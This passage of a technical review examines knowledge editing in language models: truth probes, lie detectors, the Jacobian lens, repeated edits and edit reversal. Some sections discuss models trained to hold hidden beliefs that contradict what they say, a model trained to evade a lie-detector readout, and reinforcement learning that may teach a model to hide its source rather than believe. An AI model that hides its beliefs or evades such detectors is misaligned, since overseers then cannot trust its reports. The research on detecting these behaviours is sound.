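Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to add a condition about how a model's beliefs should change as training alters its weights. An edited model can therefore meet their standard for belief without having revised its beliefs rationally, so it doesn't answer Hase and colleagues' question about rational revision.

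### Probes that tracked something other than truth

The four conditions grew out of a failure in an earlier study, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which tested two published kinds of probe on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. One, by Azaria and Mitchell, was a small neural network trained on statements labelled true or false. It did well on plain statements of scientific fact, so Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to some of the statements and tested it again.

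| Probe accuracy (Levinstein and Herrmann) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on their plain versions and on other negations | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18%, because it would misjudge the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. A probe that had learned to detect "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and score about 50%. The probes trained without negations score between these two, and a probe that detected truth would produce neither pattern.

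More varied training data would fix this fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that others would remain. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes, and in such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or being written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would still pass the accuracy test.

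The other method, by Burns and colleagues, does without labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one and lie far apart. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the probes met this demand almost perfectly and were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers, they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Coherence can't exclude such impostors, because for any property $P$ of a statement $x$,

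$$\Pr\big(x \wedge P(x)\big) + \Pr\big(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)\big) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and widely believed" therefore satisfies the sum just as well as a probe for truth.

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are correct and depend entirely on what the uncle thinks, but the uncle doesn't believe them and invests according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe might compute a correct verdict from a model's activations even though nothing in the model uses that verdict. The condition of use is meant to exclude such cases.

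### Two ways to misread a probe

A probe that separates implanted facts from genuine ones does not necessarily show that the model disbelieves the implanted facts, because it may be detecting a difference in how the model learned them. A person can remember that a fact came from a badly written textbook without doubting it. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probe detected more implanted events once it could also use traces of the synthetic documents.

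Editors that change weights directly could leave traces too. After an AlphaEdit edit, the key for 14 Irene retrieves a value vector produced by a gradient search, and that vector may look unusual regardless of what it encodes. A fair control would use the same editor to install true answers to questions the unedited model couldn't answer, because reinstalling answers it already gives would barely change the weights. If the probe also flagged these edits, it would be detecting traces of the editor.

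The opposite mistake is to trust a probe that classifies an implanted fact as true when the model drops that fact under challenge, as Slocum and colleagues' prompted models did. The model may have held a real but weak belief or only been playing along, and probes are poor at distinguishing the two. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed on these responses, especially when the right and wrong answers came under the same character prompt. A probe's classification may therefore depend on which character the model is playing.

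Friedman and Duede (2026) reply to Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They point out that a model might accept a statement without believing it. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent and argue coherently on that basis for months while privately thinking him guilty. Acceptance guides what she does in many situations, so an internal state that encoded it could meet much the same conditions as a belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by how they vary. A belief stays much the same across settings and responds to evidence, while acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that we need to observe behaviour in many contexts and that probes are too coarse to replace such observation.

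Probes can still be of some use given that conclusion, since researchers can run them in many contexts too. Slocum and colleagues, for example, took a second reading after adding a warning about false finetuning. But researchers have to decide which contexts should change a belief and which should change only acceptance, and that decision depends on what we know about how believers behave.

The best way to calibrate a probe would be to try it on models whose beliefs we know. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, came close to this with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. He found the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to other tasks. When models lied on instruction, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but all three did much worse on the 13 trained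 models. A judge model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, but this score is partly due to Cooney's verification method, which favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### One model that accepts any stated fact

Sutradhar and Roger offer the most direct comparison between a behavioural measure of implanted belief and an internal one, using the Qwen3-8B model they had trained to accept facts stated in its prompt. They put each fact in a tag and trained the model to predict only the document that followed. They also included documents with true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and the original model's answers to ordinary questions with an empty tag, no tag or an irrelevant fact.

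Their main score is the belief rate. A judge model decides whether a response follows the fact and whether it cites the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the written reasoning:

$$\text{belief rate} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{follows the fact}\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{does not cite the prompt}\}\big].$$

The second factor makes a large difference. In one experiment, the original model followed a stated fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses followed it without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the figure rose from 0.65 with 100 training facts to 0.86 with 10,000, or about 0.1 for each tenfold increase.

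These figures come from facts written by the same generator as the training facts. On facts from RippleEdits and a fact-checking dataset, the belief rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed new facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger describe most of its belief as following the tag, so the high rates may not hold for more capable models.

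Scores fell when a user pushed back. The user first asked the model about the fact and whether it was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally told the model to correct itself. Over 80 facts with four conversations each, the original model maintained the fact to the end in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Reinforcement learning that discouraged citing the prompt raised the trained model's figure to 55%. The score also requires the model to have asserted the fact in its first reply, so some failures may not be cases where it backed down.

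### The Jacobian lens

A model might follow the facts without believing them, so Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to check whether it internally registered them as false. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a hidden state from the middle of the network into a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, at that point or later.

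To build the lens for a layer $\ell$, one takes the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at some position $t$ and works out how a tiny change to it would alter the final layer's hidden states at that position and every later one, $t' \ge t$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. On a single prompt, it mixes the general tendency of a state to bring up a word with the use that this prompt happens to make of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

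$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then applies the model's own last step, the matrix $W_U$ that converts a final hidden state into scores for tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

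The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It works in late layers but gives unreadable results in earlier ones, where the network represents the same content differently.

Sutradhar and Roger fitted their lens on the original Qwen3-8B, using only 24 short texts. At each position and layer, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many came from a list of falsity-related words, with 15 in English, such as "false", "wrong" and "myth", and 35 in Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The readings below come from the end of the tag, when the model has just processed the fact but not yet a question.

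| Falsity words among the top ten (Sutradhar and Roger) | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| SDF model, the fact it was trained on | 0.006 | – |
| SDF model, a fact from another SDF model | 0.324 | – |
| Model trained to accept stated facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

In the original model, the top ten contain about one falsity word for every two readings of a false fact, and almost none for a true fact. In the model trained to accept stated facts, the counts for false and true facts are similar. The two SDF rows are the most informative because they show that the lens can still detect falsity in a finetuned model when the model hasn't learned the fact. Sutradhar and Roger also refitted the lens on each trained model, in case finetuning had altered the network too much for the original lens to work, and the results hardly changed.

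### What a missing falsity word shows

A low count might still mean that training had made the model less inclined to flag any falsehood, whatever it believed. Sutradhar and Roger found signs of this when they put other false statements in the prompt without the tag. The original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34, so training had greatly reduced the count for false statements in general. The tag reduced the trained models' counts further, to at most 0.01.

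The lens also shows only part of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. It predicted a word in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" did appear at the same points in the passage. The model had evidently used the tense in both cases but made the word available only when the question called for it. A model could likewise treat a statement as false without "false" appearing in the lens.

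The lens also has technical limits. It works best for concepts that fit in a single token, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) it is most informative in the middle layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the lens mathematically to the best possible linear readout and describes how nonlinear effects make the two differ.

A stricter test is whether the readings predict which facts a model will hold under push-back. They did not before reinforcement learning, when the rank correlation between a fact's falsity count and how often the model held it was 0.03 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26). The low average count therefore did not indicate that the model would fail to hold its facts in more than half of the conversations. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to hold facts with more falsity words less often.

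These results suggest that the trained model was not about to say that the facts it was trained on were false. They count against a simple kind of pretence, in which a model repeats a claim while words for error are prominent in its activations. They don't show whether the model believes the claim or only accepts it, as a barrister can accept a client's case without believing it.

### Training against the measure

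Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning rewarded the model for almost the same thing that the belief rate measures. They warn that the model may therefore have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning, which presumably gave it fewer chances to cite its source.

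The lens reading is a better check than the belief rate because it was not part of the reward. But the reward could still have influenced it, because a model that wrote "this is false" would usually have lost its reward, and the lens measures which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write. Gurnee and colleagues showed that training a model to write certain words in one context can change lens readings in others. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted.

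Using an internal measure as the training target itself would probably be worse. A truth probe of the kind Slocum and colleagues used computes $z = w^\top h + b$ and classifies a statement as true when $z$ is positive. If $z$ is negative, the smallest change to the hidden state that brings it to the threshold is

$$\delta = -\,\frac{z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

An edit can flip a probe's output by moving the hidden state along one direction out of thousands. If later layers make little use of that direction, the model behaves as before. AlphaEdit already finds its desired values by gradient search, so its developers could easily add the probe's output to the objective. Every edit might then pass the probe, but passing would be almost no evidence of what the model believes.

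*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal readout for knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model trained to evade it. The paper recommends using the readout as one signal among several. For edits, evaluators could keep their probes secret from the people who build the editors, or train new probes on the edited model at other layers. This is the same defence as withholding kinds of behavioural test, and it has the same weakness, which is that editors can be built to pass the tests once they are public.

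### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

Internal evidence is much stronger when changing the state that researchers found also changes the model's behaviour as the supposed belief would predict. This tests whether the model uses that state, the condition that a probe alone can't establish. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements were true and shifted its activations along a direction from truth towards falsehood, or the reverse. They measured how this changed the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

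A state that controlled only those two words would be a poor candidate for a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model represents it as true that umbrellas keep people dry, and someone shifts that state towards falsehood. When asked what to take out in the rain, the model should then recommend something worse than an umbrella, such as a newspaper.

Gurnee and colleagues carried out interventions with the kind of control such a test needs. They asked Claude to think of an item in a category, say a sport, and then name it. Each token has its own direction in the lens. If $V$ holds the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", then $c = V^\dagger h$ gives the strength of each in the hidden state ($V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). The researchers swapped the two strengths and left everything else alone:

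$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Claude then said that it had been thinking of rugby. Across many categories, the swapped-in item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part that the lens captures, which made up only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swaps with the lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swaps of the same size with the rest succeeded in 5%, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the changed answers.

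The lens directions are defined by their effect on which words a model says, so it isn't very surprising that they change its reports. A test of belief should look at behaviour further from the words involved. One of Sutradhar and Roger's stated facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one of their questions asked how high Canada's capital is. Researchers could add the direction for "false" while the model reads the fact and see whether its estimate drops towards Ottawa's real elevation of about 70 metres. They should also try this on facts from pretraining. If the intervention affected both kinds of fact similarly, that would be good evidence that the model handles them through the same state.

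Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test, because nobody understands a model's overall workings well enough to say how a change of belief should affect its output. Edited facts are easier to test, since researchers choose the fact and can write down some of its consequences in advance. With 14 Irene, they could shift whatever state represents Hind's discovery as true towards representing it as false, then repeat the open question and the choice test. If the model went back to answering "Aubert" in both, the new answer would depend on that state and the old one would still be available. If the model instead gave no name, or a random one, the edit would more plausibly have erased the old answer. If nothing changed, we would learn little, because the researchers might have found the wrong state or the model might store the fact in several places.

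## What repeated edits to the same fact do to a model

Facts that change once often change again, so a model sometimes needs a second edit to the same fact. The second edit is also another way to study what the first one did. It has only one answer to displace if the first edit replaced the old answer, but two if the first edit merely added a new answer beside the old one.

Gu and colleagues tested re-editing in three rounds on the 1,000 questions from their choice test. The first round was the set of edits already described, which installed the true answers and, for example, changed Llama's answer from "Aubert" to "John Russell Hind". In the second round, they edited the same model again to install the dataset's false alternatives, such as "Karl Ludwig Harding". In the third, they reinstalled the true answers.

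| Picks the target answer, no passage (Gu and colleagues) | Round one (Hind) | Round two (Harding) | Round three (Hind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

No editor returns to its first-round rate. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave "persistent representational residues" in the model, and that these permanently reduce its ability to return to an earlier state. They also conclude that implanted answers are much more brittle than those learned in pretraining.

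### A harder target in round two

The low rates in round two have no baseline, so they may not show a collapse. Gu and colleagues' prompt offers two names, the original answer and the current target, so in round two the model was probably choosing between Aubert and Harding. Nobody reports how often the unedited model picks Harding over Aubert. If it does so on 5% of questions, RLEdit's 8.4% is a small gain.

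The false answers may well be harder to install. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF worked worst on the claims the unedited model rated least likely, and AlphaEdit's results with unrelated passages suggest something similar. In round two, when the target was false, adding an unrelated passage cut how often its model picked the target from 56.6% to 28.0%. In rounds one and three, when the target was true, the rate with an unrelated passage was still 69.4% and 64.6%. If re-editing itself made answers brittle, the rate in round three should have been closer to that in round two.

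Gu and colleagues also report that the model returned to its original answer on far more questions in round two. This could happen without the original belief returning. Suppose the original answer is Aubert, the first edit aims to change it to Hind, and the second aims to change it to Harding. If the model then ranks Hind first, Aubert second and Harding third, it will pick Aubert when offered only Aubert and Harding, which counts as a return to the original answer. A prompt with all three names would show whether the second edit had failed to displace the first.

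### What round three shows

Rounds one and three are easier to compare because they share a target. Between them, AlphaEdit's rate fell by 22.6 points and RLEdit's by 14.1, which is far too large a change to be due to chance. UltraEdit's fell by 3.1 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about two points if the rounds are treated as independent, and rewording the prompt changed the unedited model's rate by a similar amount.

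With passages in the prompt, the results are mixed.

| Picks Hind, round one → round three (Gu and colleagues) | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 79.4% → 56.8% | 41.9% → 27.8% | 37.3% → 34.2% |
| Unrelated passage | 69.4% → 64.6% | 21.9% → 16.2% | 20.0% → 17.2% |
| Passage supports Aubert | 5.9% → 13.5% | 15.9% → 17.0% | 14.5% → 14.6% |
| Passage supports Hind | 93.5% → 96.0% | 89.1% → 89.7% | 88.9% → 88.8% |
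| Passage supports Harding | 53.6% → 60.8% | 36.6% → 27.0% | 30.1% → 30.4% |

Seven of the fifteen rates are higher in round three than in round one, though several rose only slightly. Gu and colleagues base their conclusion on the first two rows, the only ones in which all three editors did worse. AlphaEdit's model did better in the other three rows. A passage about Aubert brought back the original answer less often after three rounds than after one, so repeated editing seems to have weakened the original answer further.

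After the third round of edits with AlphaEdit, the model picked Hind on 56.8% of questions with no added passage and on 64.6% with a few lines of unrelated text. A conflict left over in the weights doesn't explain why unrelated text would raise the rate. The result may depend on the wording of the prompt.

The uncertainty about which questions they counted matters for these three rates too. If they sorted questions into surface compliance and surface failure separately after each round, each rate covers a different set of questions.

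Even a clear drop wouldn't establish a lasting residue. Gu and colleagues infer the residue from the model's choices and don't measure it in the weights. They also stop after round three, so they can't know whether later rounds would have restored the first-round rate.

The model had undergone 3,000 edits by the end of round three, compared with 1,000 after round one. To separate the effect of conflict from that of volume, researchers would need a control model that received the Hind edits three times in a row. Another useful control would receive the Hind edits, then 1,000 edits to unrelated facts, then the Hind edits again. If both controls recovered fully and the Hind–Harding–Hind model didn't, the conflict between answers would be the likely cause.

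### How an editor can mix old and new answers

The editing methods' formulas suggest a simpler way that part of an old value could remain after an edit. As shown earlier, a MEMIT edit covers only the fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the distance to the desired value. With $s = 4$, the key for 14 Irene retrieves a mixture of 80% "Hind" and 20% "Aubert" after round one. Each later edit covers 80% of the distance from the current value to its own target.

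AlphaEdit behaves differently because it protects the keys of earlier edits. In round two, the key for 14 Irene is among those keys, so the editor has to change what the key retrieves while also keeping it the same. If $n$ earlier edits used the same key, the minimization covers only

$$\frac{s}{1+(n+1)s}$$

of the distance, where $s$ is now the squared length of the key after projection into the null space. The second edit can never cover more than half of the distance, or the third more than a third.

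| What the key retrieves (calculated for $s = 4$) | Aubert | Hind | Harding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, after round one | 20% | 80% | – |
| MEMIT, after round two | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| MEMIT, after round three | 0.8% | 83.2% | 16% |
| AlphaEdit, after round one | 20% | 80% | – |
| AlphaEdit, after round two | 11.1% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| AlphaEdit, after round three | 7.7% | 61.5% | 30.8% |

With MEMIT, the latest edit mostly determines the result. AlphaEdit comes close to averaging every edit the fact has received, so after edits to Hind, then Harding, then Hind again, the mixture is about two parts Hind to one part Harding. This mixture is a kind of residue, but it isn't permanent. Another edit to Hind would raise his share to 71%, and an editor that dropped 14 Irene from its protected keys could overwrite the mixture immediately.

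The calculation assumes a single layer and the same desired value for Hind both times, but AlphaEdit edits five layers in turn, and the later ones make up part of the shortfall. The calculation also assumes that Gu and colleagues carried the protected keys over from one round to the next, as sequential editing with AlphaEdit normally requires. They could test the explanation by clearing those keys between rounds.

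A blurred value would fit some of the results. AlphaEdit's rates in rounds two and three, 56.6% and 56.8%, are close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference between two names. Aubert's shrinking share also fits the weaker effect of passages that support him. RLEdit needs a separate explanation, because its model picked Hind on only 27.8% of questions in round three, less often than the unedited model did. RLEdit's training reward includes performance on recent edits, so its hypernetwork may also have learned to avoid overwriting them.

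*CollabEdit* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest thing to the missing control. The researchers studied how several organisations could edit one model together, and wanted to detect when two of them had submitted the same edit. They therefore repeated the same MEMIT edits and tracked the residual, which is the gap between the value a key retrieves and the desired value. The residual shrank quickly, and its norm was below 0.01 after 12 repeats, as the formula predicts. At least with MEMIT, then, repetition alone does not build up an obstacle in the edited layer. But the experiment measured only this residual, which is part of MEMIT's own equation, and not the answers the model selected or generated.

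Zheng and colleagues assume that when two edits from different rounds conflict, the later one overwrites the earlier. That is nearly right for standard MEMIT but less so for their improved version, which adds the keys of past edits to MEMIT's estimate of what to preserve. After 1,000 further rounds of editing other facts, efficacy on the oldest edits to GPT-J fell from 99.3% to 84.6% with the standard estimate, but only to 97.3% with the improved one. This protection against forgetting should also make the old edits harder to replace when the facts change again.

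Conflicting edits made in the same round are worse, because neither is the latest. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model 1,000 pairs of contradictory edits at once, 37% of its answers matched the edit they wanted to keep. Adding related edits that supported the preferred answer raised the figure to 77.6%.

Even two compatible edits can interfere with each other if they concern the same subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) traces this to MEMIT's subject-based keys. If one batch contains two facts about 14 Irene, the same key has to retrieve two different values. *OneEdit* (2024) keeps a record of each weight update so that conflicting edits don't mix. When a fact changes again, the system removes the old update before making the new edit.

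### Editing a fact away and back

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested a shorter sequence of edits on questions with several correct answers, such as which awards the Israeli writer Uri Avnery received. The first edit replaced a correct answer with another answer, and the second restored the correct one. If editing were fully reversible, the model should then treat all of Avnery's awards as it did before the edits.

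Their main measure, the ignore rate, is the share of the other correct answers that became less probable than in the unedited model. If $O$ is the set of correct answers and $o_1$ the restored one,

$$\text{IR} = \frac{1}{|O|-1}\sum_{o \in O,\; o \neq o_1} \mathbf{1}\{P_\theta(o \mid x) > P_{\theta'}(o \mid x)\}.$$

They split the dataset by whether the edited answers were close in meaning to the other correct ones (easy) or not (hard).

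| GPT-J (Li and colleagues) | Edits succeed, easy | Ignore rate, easy | Edits succeed, hard | Ignore rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 99.96% | 96.43% | 100.0% | 97.48% |
| MEND | 99.44% | 90.96% | 99.12% | 87.64% |
| ROME | 99.66% | 67.35% | 99.80% | 78.98% |
| MEMIT | 99.52% | 56.91% | 99.72% | 72.03% |
| MEMIT, with three correct answers as targets | 93.96% | 2.48% | 80.34% | 3.84% |

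The edits almost always succeeded on the answer they targeted, but most of the other correct answers lost probability. Li and colleagues overstate this result when they call it irreversible damage to the model's knowledge. The ignore rate counts any fall in probability, however small, so answers that drifted up or down at random would score 50%, not far below MEMIT's 56.91%. The second edit also makes one award much more probable, which tends to take probability from the rest. A single edit towards that award, made on the unedited model, might have done the same. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the damage came from making two edits instead of one.

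The last row of the table also counts against irreversibility. When Li and colleagues used three correct answers as targets instead of one, the ignore rate fell almost to zero. Part of the improvement is trivial, because the edit now taught some of the tested answers. But the result still shows that the loss depends on the edit's targets. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower claim that restoring the old answer does not return the model to its original state.

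Li and colleagues also re-edited facts to a third answer without returning to the first. On GPT-J, the newest answer was more probable than the intermediate one in at least 95.9% of cases for all four editors, and the second edit removed between 82% and nearly 100% of the intermediate answer's probability. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, MEMIT removed only 32%. These results look much better than those from Gu and colleagues' second round, partly because comparing two probabilities is an easier test than asking the model to choose.

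Re-editing failed when the second edit stated the relationship in reverse. In one example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. When asked whose husband Jacques is, the model may still answer "Marie". On GPT-J, ROME's second edit left the probability of the outdated answer practically unchanged, because ROME stored that edit under "Jacques" and left the first one under "Marie" untouched.

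### Damage from edits to other facts

An edit can also fade without anyone editing that fact again. In MEMIT's formula, an edit with key $k_j$ changes what another key $k$ retrieves by

$$\Delta_j k = \frac{k_j^\top C_0^{-1} k}{1+s_j}\,(m_j - Wk_j).$$

The numerator measures the overlap between the two keys. If $s_j = 4$ and the overlap is 0.04, each edit shifts the other fact by 0.8% of a typical edit's size. A thousand such shifts add up to about 25% of a typical edit if they point in random directions, and to eight times the size of a typical edit if they all point the same way. The total change to the weights grows the same way, and later edits start from values that earlier edits have already shifted.

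By 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had reported that editing at scale leads to gradual and catastrophic forgetting, and Yang and colleagues had shown that ROME can make a model collapse. This is a different problem from a conflict between Hind and Harding. In Fang and colleagues' own results, AlphaEdit disturbed neighbouring facts after 2,000 edits to different facts, so some of the decline in Gu and colleagues' third round could have happened without any re-editing.

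Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric account of the damage. A model's hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction is about 100 million times as strong as the weakest. For a direction $u_k$ with singular value $\sigma_k$ over $n$ samples, they compare the change $c_k$ that an edit causes with the usual size of the signal:

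$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often exceeds the ordinary signal in many directions. For example, a change of 0.01 is negligible where the signal is usually around 10, but ten times the signal where it is usually 0.001. They also found that directions where the signal is usually weak deteriorate quickly as edits accumulate. They don't assume that these directions carry anything important, so these findings alone don't show that the model loses knowledge. In their experiments, however, editors that change weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple baseline that looked facts up in an external store did better in every condition.

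Newer editors keep working through many more edits than ROME and MEMIT did. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that its editor keeps high efficacy through 5,000 edits on both CounterFact and ZsRE, with every earlier edit retested at each checkpoint. The editor writes facts into the embeddings of a separate memory activated by particular wordings, and it penalizes large changes to embeddings that unrelated text is likely to use. *HiEdit* edits different layers for different facts. Its case study follows Llama-3-8B through 20,000 edits, by which point models edited with finetuning, AlphaEdit or RLEdit often produce broken output or lose edits, especially early ones. The case study uses selected examples, so it illustrates these failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

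Training on richer text also seems to limit forgetting. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces new facts through stories in five successive batches. Performance on the earlier batches declined modestly, and MMLU scores did not fall. Luo and colleagues call editing robust because accuracy on their first edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% after four more edits. Five edits are too few to conclude much about editors meant to make thousands, and the first edit was weak even before the later ones.

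An average score over all past edits can hide which ones a model loses. *ForgetBench* (2026) therefore tests individual edits repeatedly as they age, and notes that existing benchmarks show little about how any one edit fades.

### Tests of re-editing since 2025

A model can keep 20,000 edits to different facts and still be hard to re-edit, since an editing method that preserves earlier edits is more likely to block a later correction to one of them. Few recent studies test this. *EvoEdit* (2025) introduces MRLF-Bench, a benchmark whose Wikidata entries change over successive periods, as a re-editing test requires.

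*RAG or Learning?* (2026) uses the editor WISE to update facts through several dated versions. The edited model kept giving the most recent answer, even when an earlier one was correct for the date in the question. Gu and colleagues would count that as successful overwriting, but a person who learns of a new prime minister still knows who held the office before. WISE keeps its edits in an added memory, so the result doesn't show that AlphaEdit or RLEdit would overwrite as thoroughly.

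*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) uses re-editing as a baseline for its method of removing edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues made 100 edits to a model, then used AlphaEdit to push 50 of those facts back towards the unedited model's predictions. They had no access to the unedited model at that stage, so they used an approximation of it as the target. The table shows how often the next predicted token matched the unedited model's on the re-edited facts, and how often the predicted token stayed the same on the other 50.

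| Llama-3-8B (Jiang and colleagues) | Match before re-editing | Match after re-editing | Match of the approximation itself | Other edits unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, first edited with ROME | 28% | 76% | 79% | 91% |
| CounterFact, first edited with AlphaEdit | 26% | 51% | 51% | 79% |
| ZsRE, first edited with ROME | 3% | 61% | 79% | 86% |
| ZsRE, first edited with AlphaEdit | 5% | 40% | 44% | 46% |

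In three of the four rows, re-editing came within four points of the approximation it targeted. The facts were therefore not especially resistant to a second edit, and most of the shortfall came from the approximation itself. The side effects were more serious. After ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, re-editing 50 facts changed the predictions for more than half of the others. The results vary a good deal between runs and models. On Mistral-7B, the same ZsRE procedure reached 98% on the re-edited facts and left 71% of the others unchanged.

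## Whether an edit can be undone

Anyone who saved a model's weights before an edit can undo it exactly by reloading them. This works for every editing method, so it can't help us compare them. Editing the fact back to its old answer only adds a second change to the first. Removing the edit using only the edited weights is much harder. If doing so brings back "Aubert", the weights apparently still held some connection between 14 Irene and Aubert while the model was answering "John Russell Hind".

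Researchers took up this problem because someone could edit a false claim into an open model and upload it for others to use. They first tried to detect edits. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes simple classifiers that recognise edited facts from a model's last hidden state and its output probabilities. ROME's edits stood out in the hidden states, while MEND's looked much like unedited facts. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) then reversed edits made in the prompt. They trained special tokens that led a model to disregard the false statement before the question, and recovered over 80% of the original outputs. Because those edits never changed the weights, this result doesn't show whether editing the weights overwrites the original fact.

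### Taking an edit out of a small matrix

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, turned to edits in the weights. Their method takes advantage of the simple form of ROME's update, which is the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + uv^\top.$$

A tiny invented matrix shows how this helps. Suppose the key for 14 Irene has two entries, and the matrix turns it into two numbers, one for "Aubert" and one for "Hind". Before the edit,

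$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wk=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the model answers "Aubert". The edit should make the key retrieve 0 for Aubert and 5 for Hind. Taking $u$ as the difference between the desired and present values, $(-2, 5)$, and $v$ as $(0, 1)$ gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'k=\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

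The key now retrieves nothing for Aubert. Singular value decomposition splits $W'$ into two such vector products, with strengths of about 5.4 and 1.8:

$$W' \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.4&-2.3\\-0.8&4.9\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.3\\0.8&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stronger component is close to the edit itself, whose entries are 0, −2, 0 and 5. If we drop that component, the key retrieves 1.9 for Aubert and 0.9 for Hind, so the old answer, Aubert, leads again. We can do this without having seen $W$.

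It doesn't always work. If the matrix also held an unrelated association with a strength of 9, dropping the strongest component would delete that association and leave the edit in place. The direction of $v$ matters too. With $v = (1, 0)$, the edited matrix is

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key retrieves 0 and 5 as before, but this matrix has only one component. Dropping that component leaves nothing, because this edit actually erased Aubert.

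### How often the original output returns

Youssef and colleagues used ROME to edit 310 facts from CounterFact, one at a time, and then dropped the strongest components of the edited matrix. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. They also recorded how often the model still produced the edit's target. For editing methods that change several matrices, they dropped the same number of components from each.

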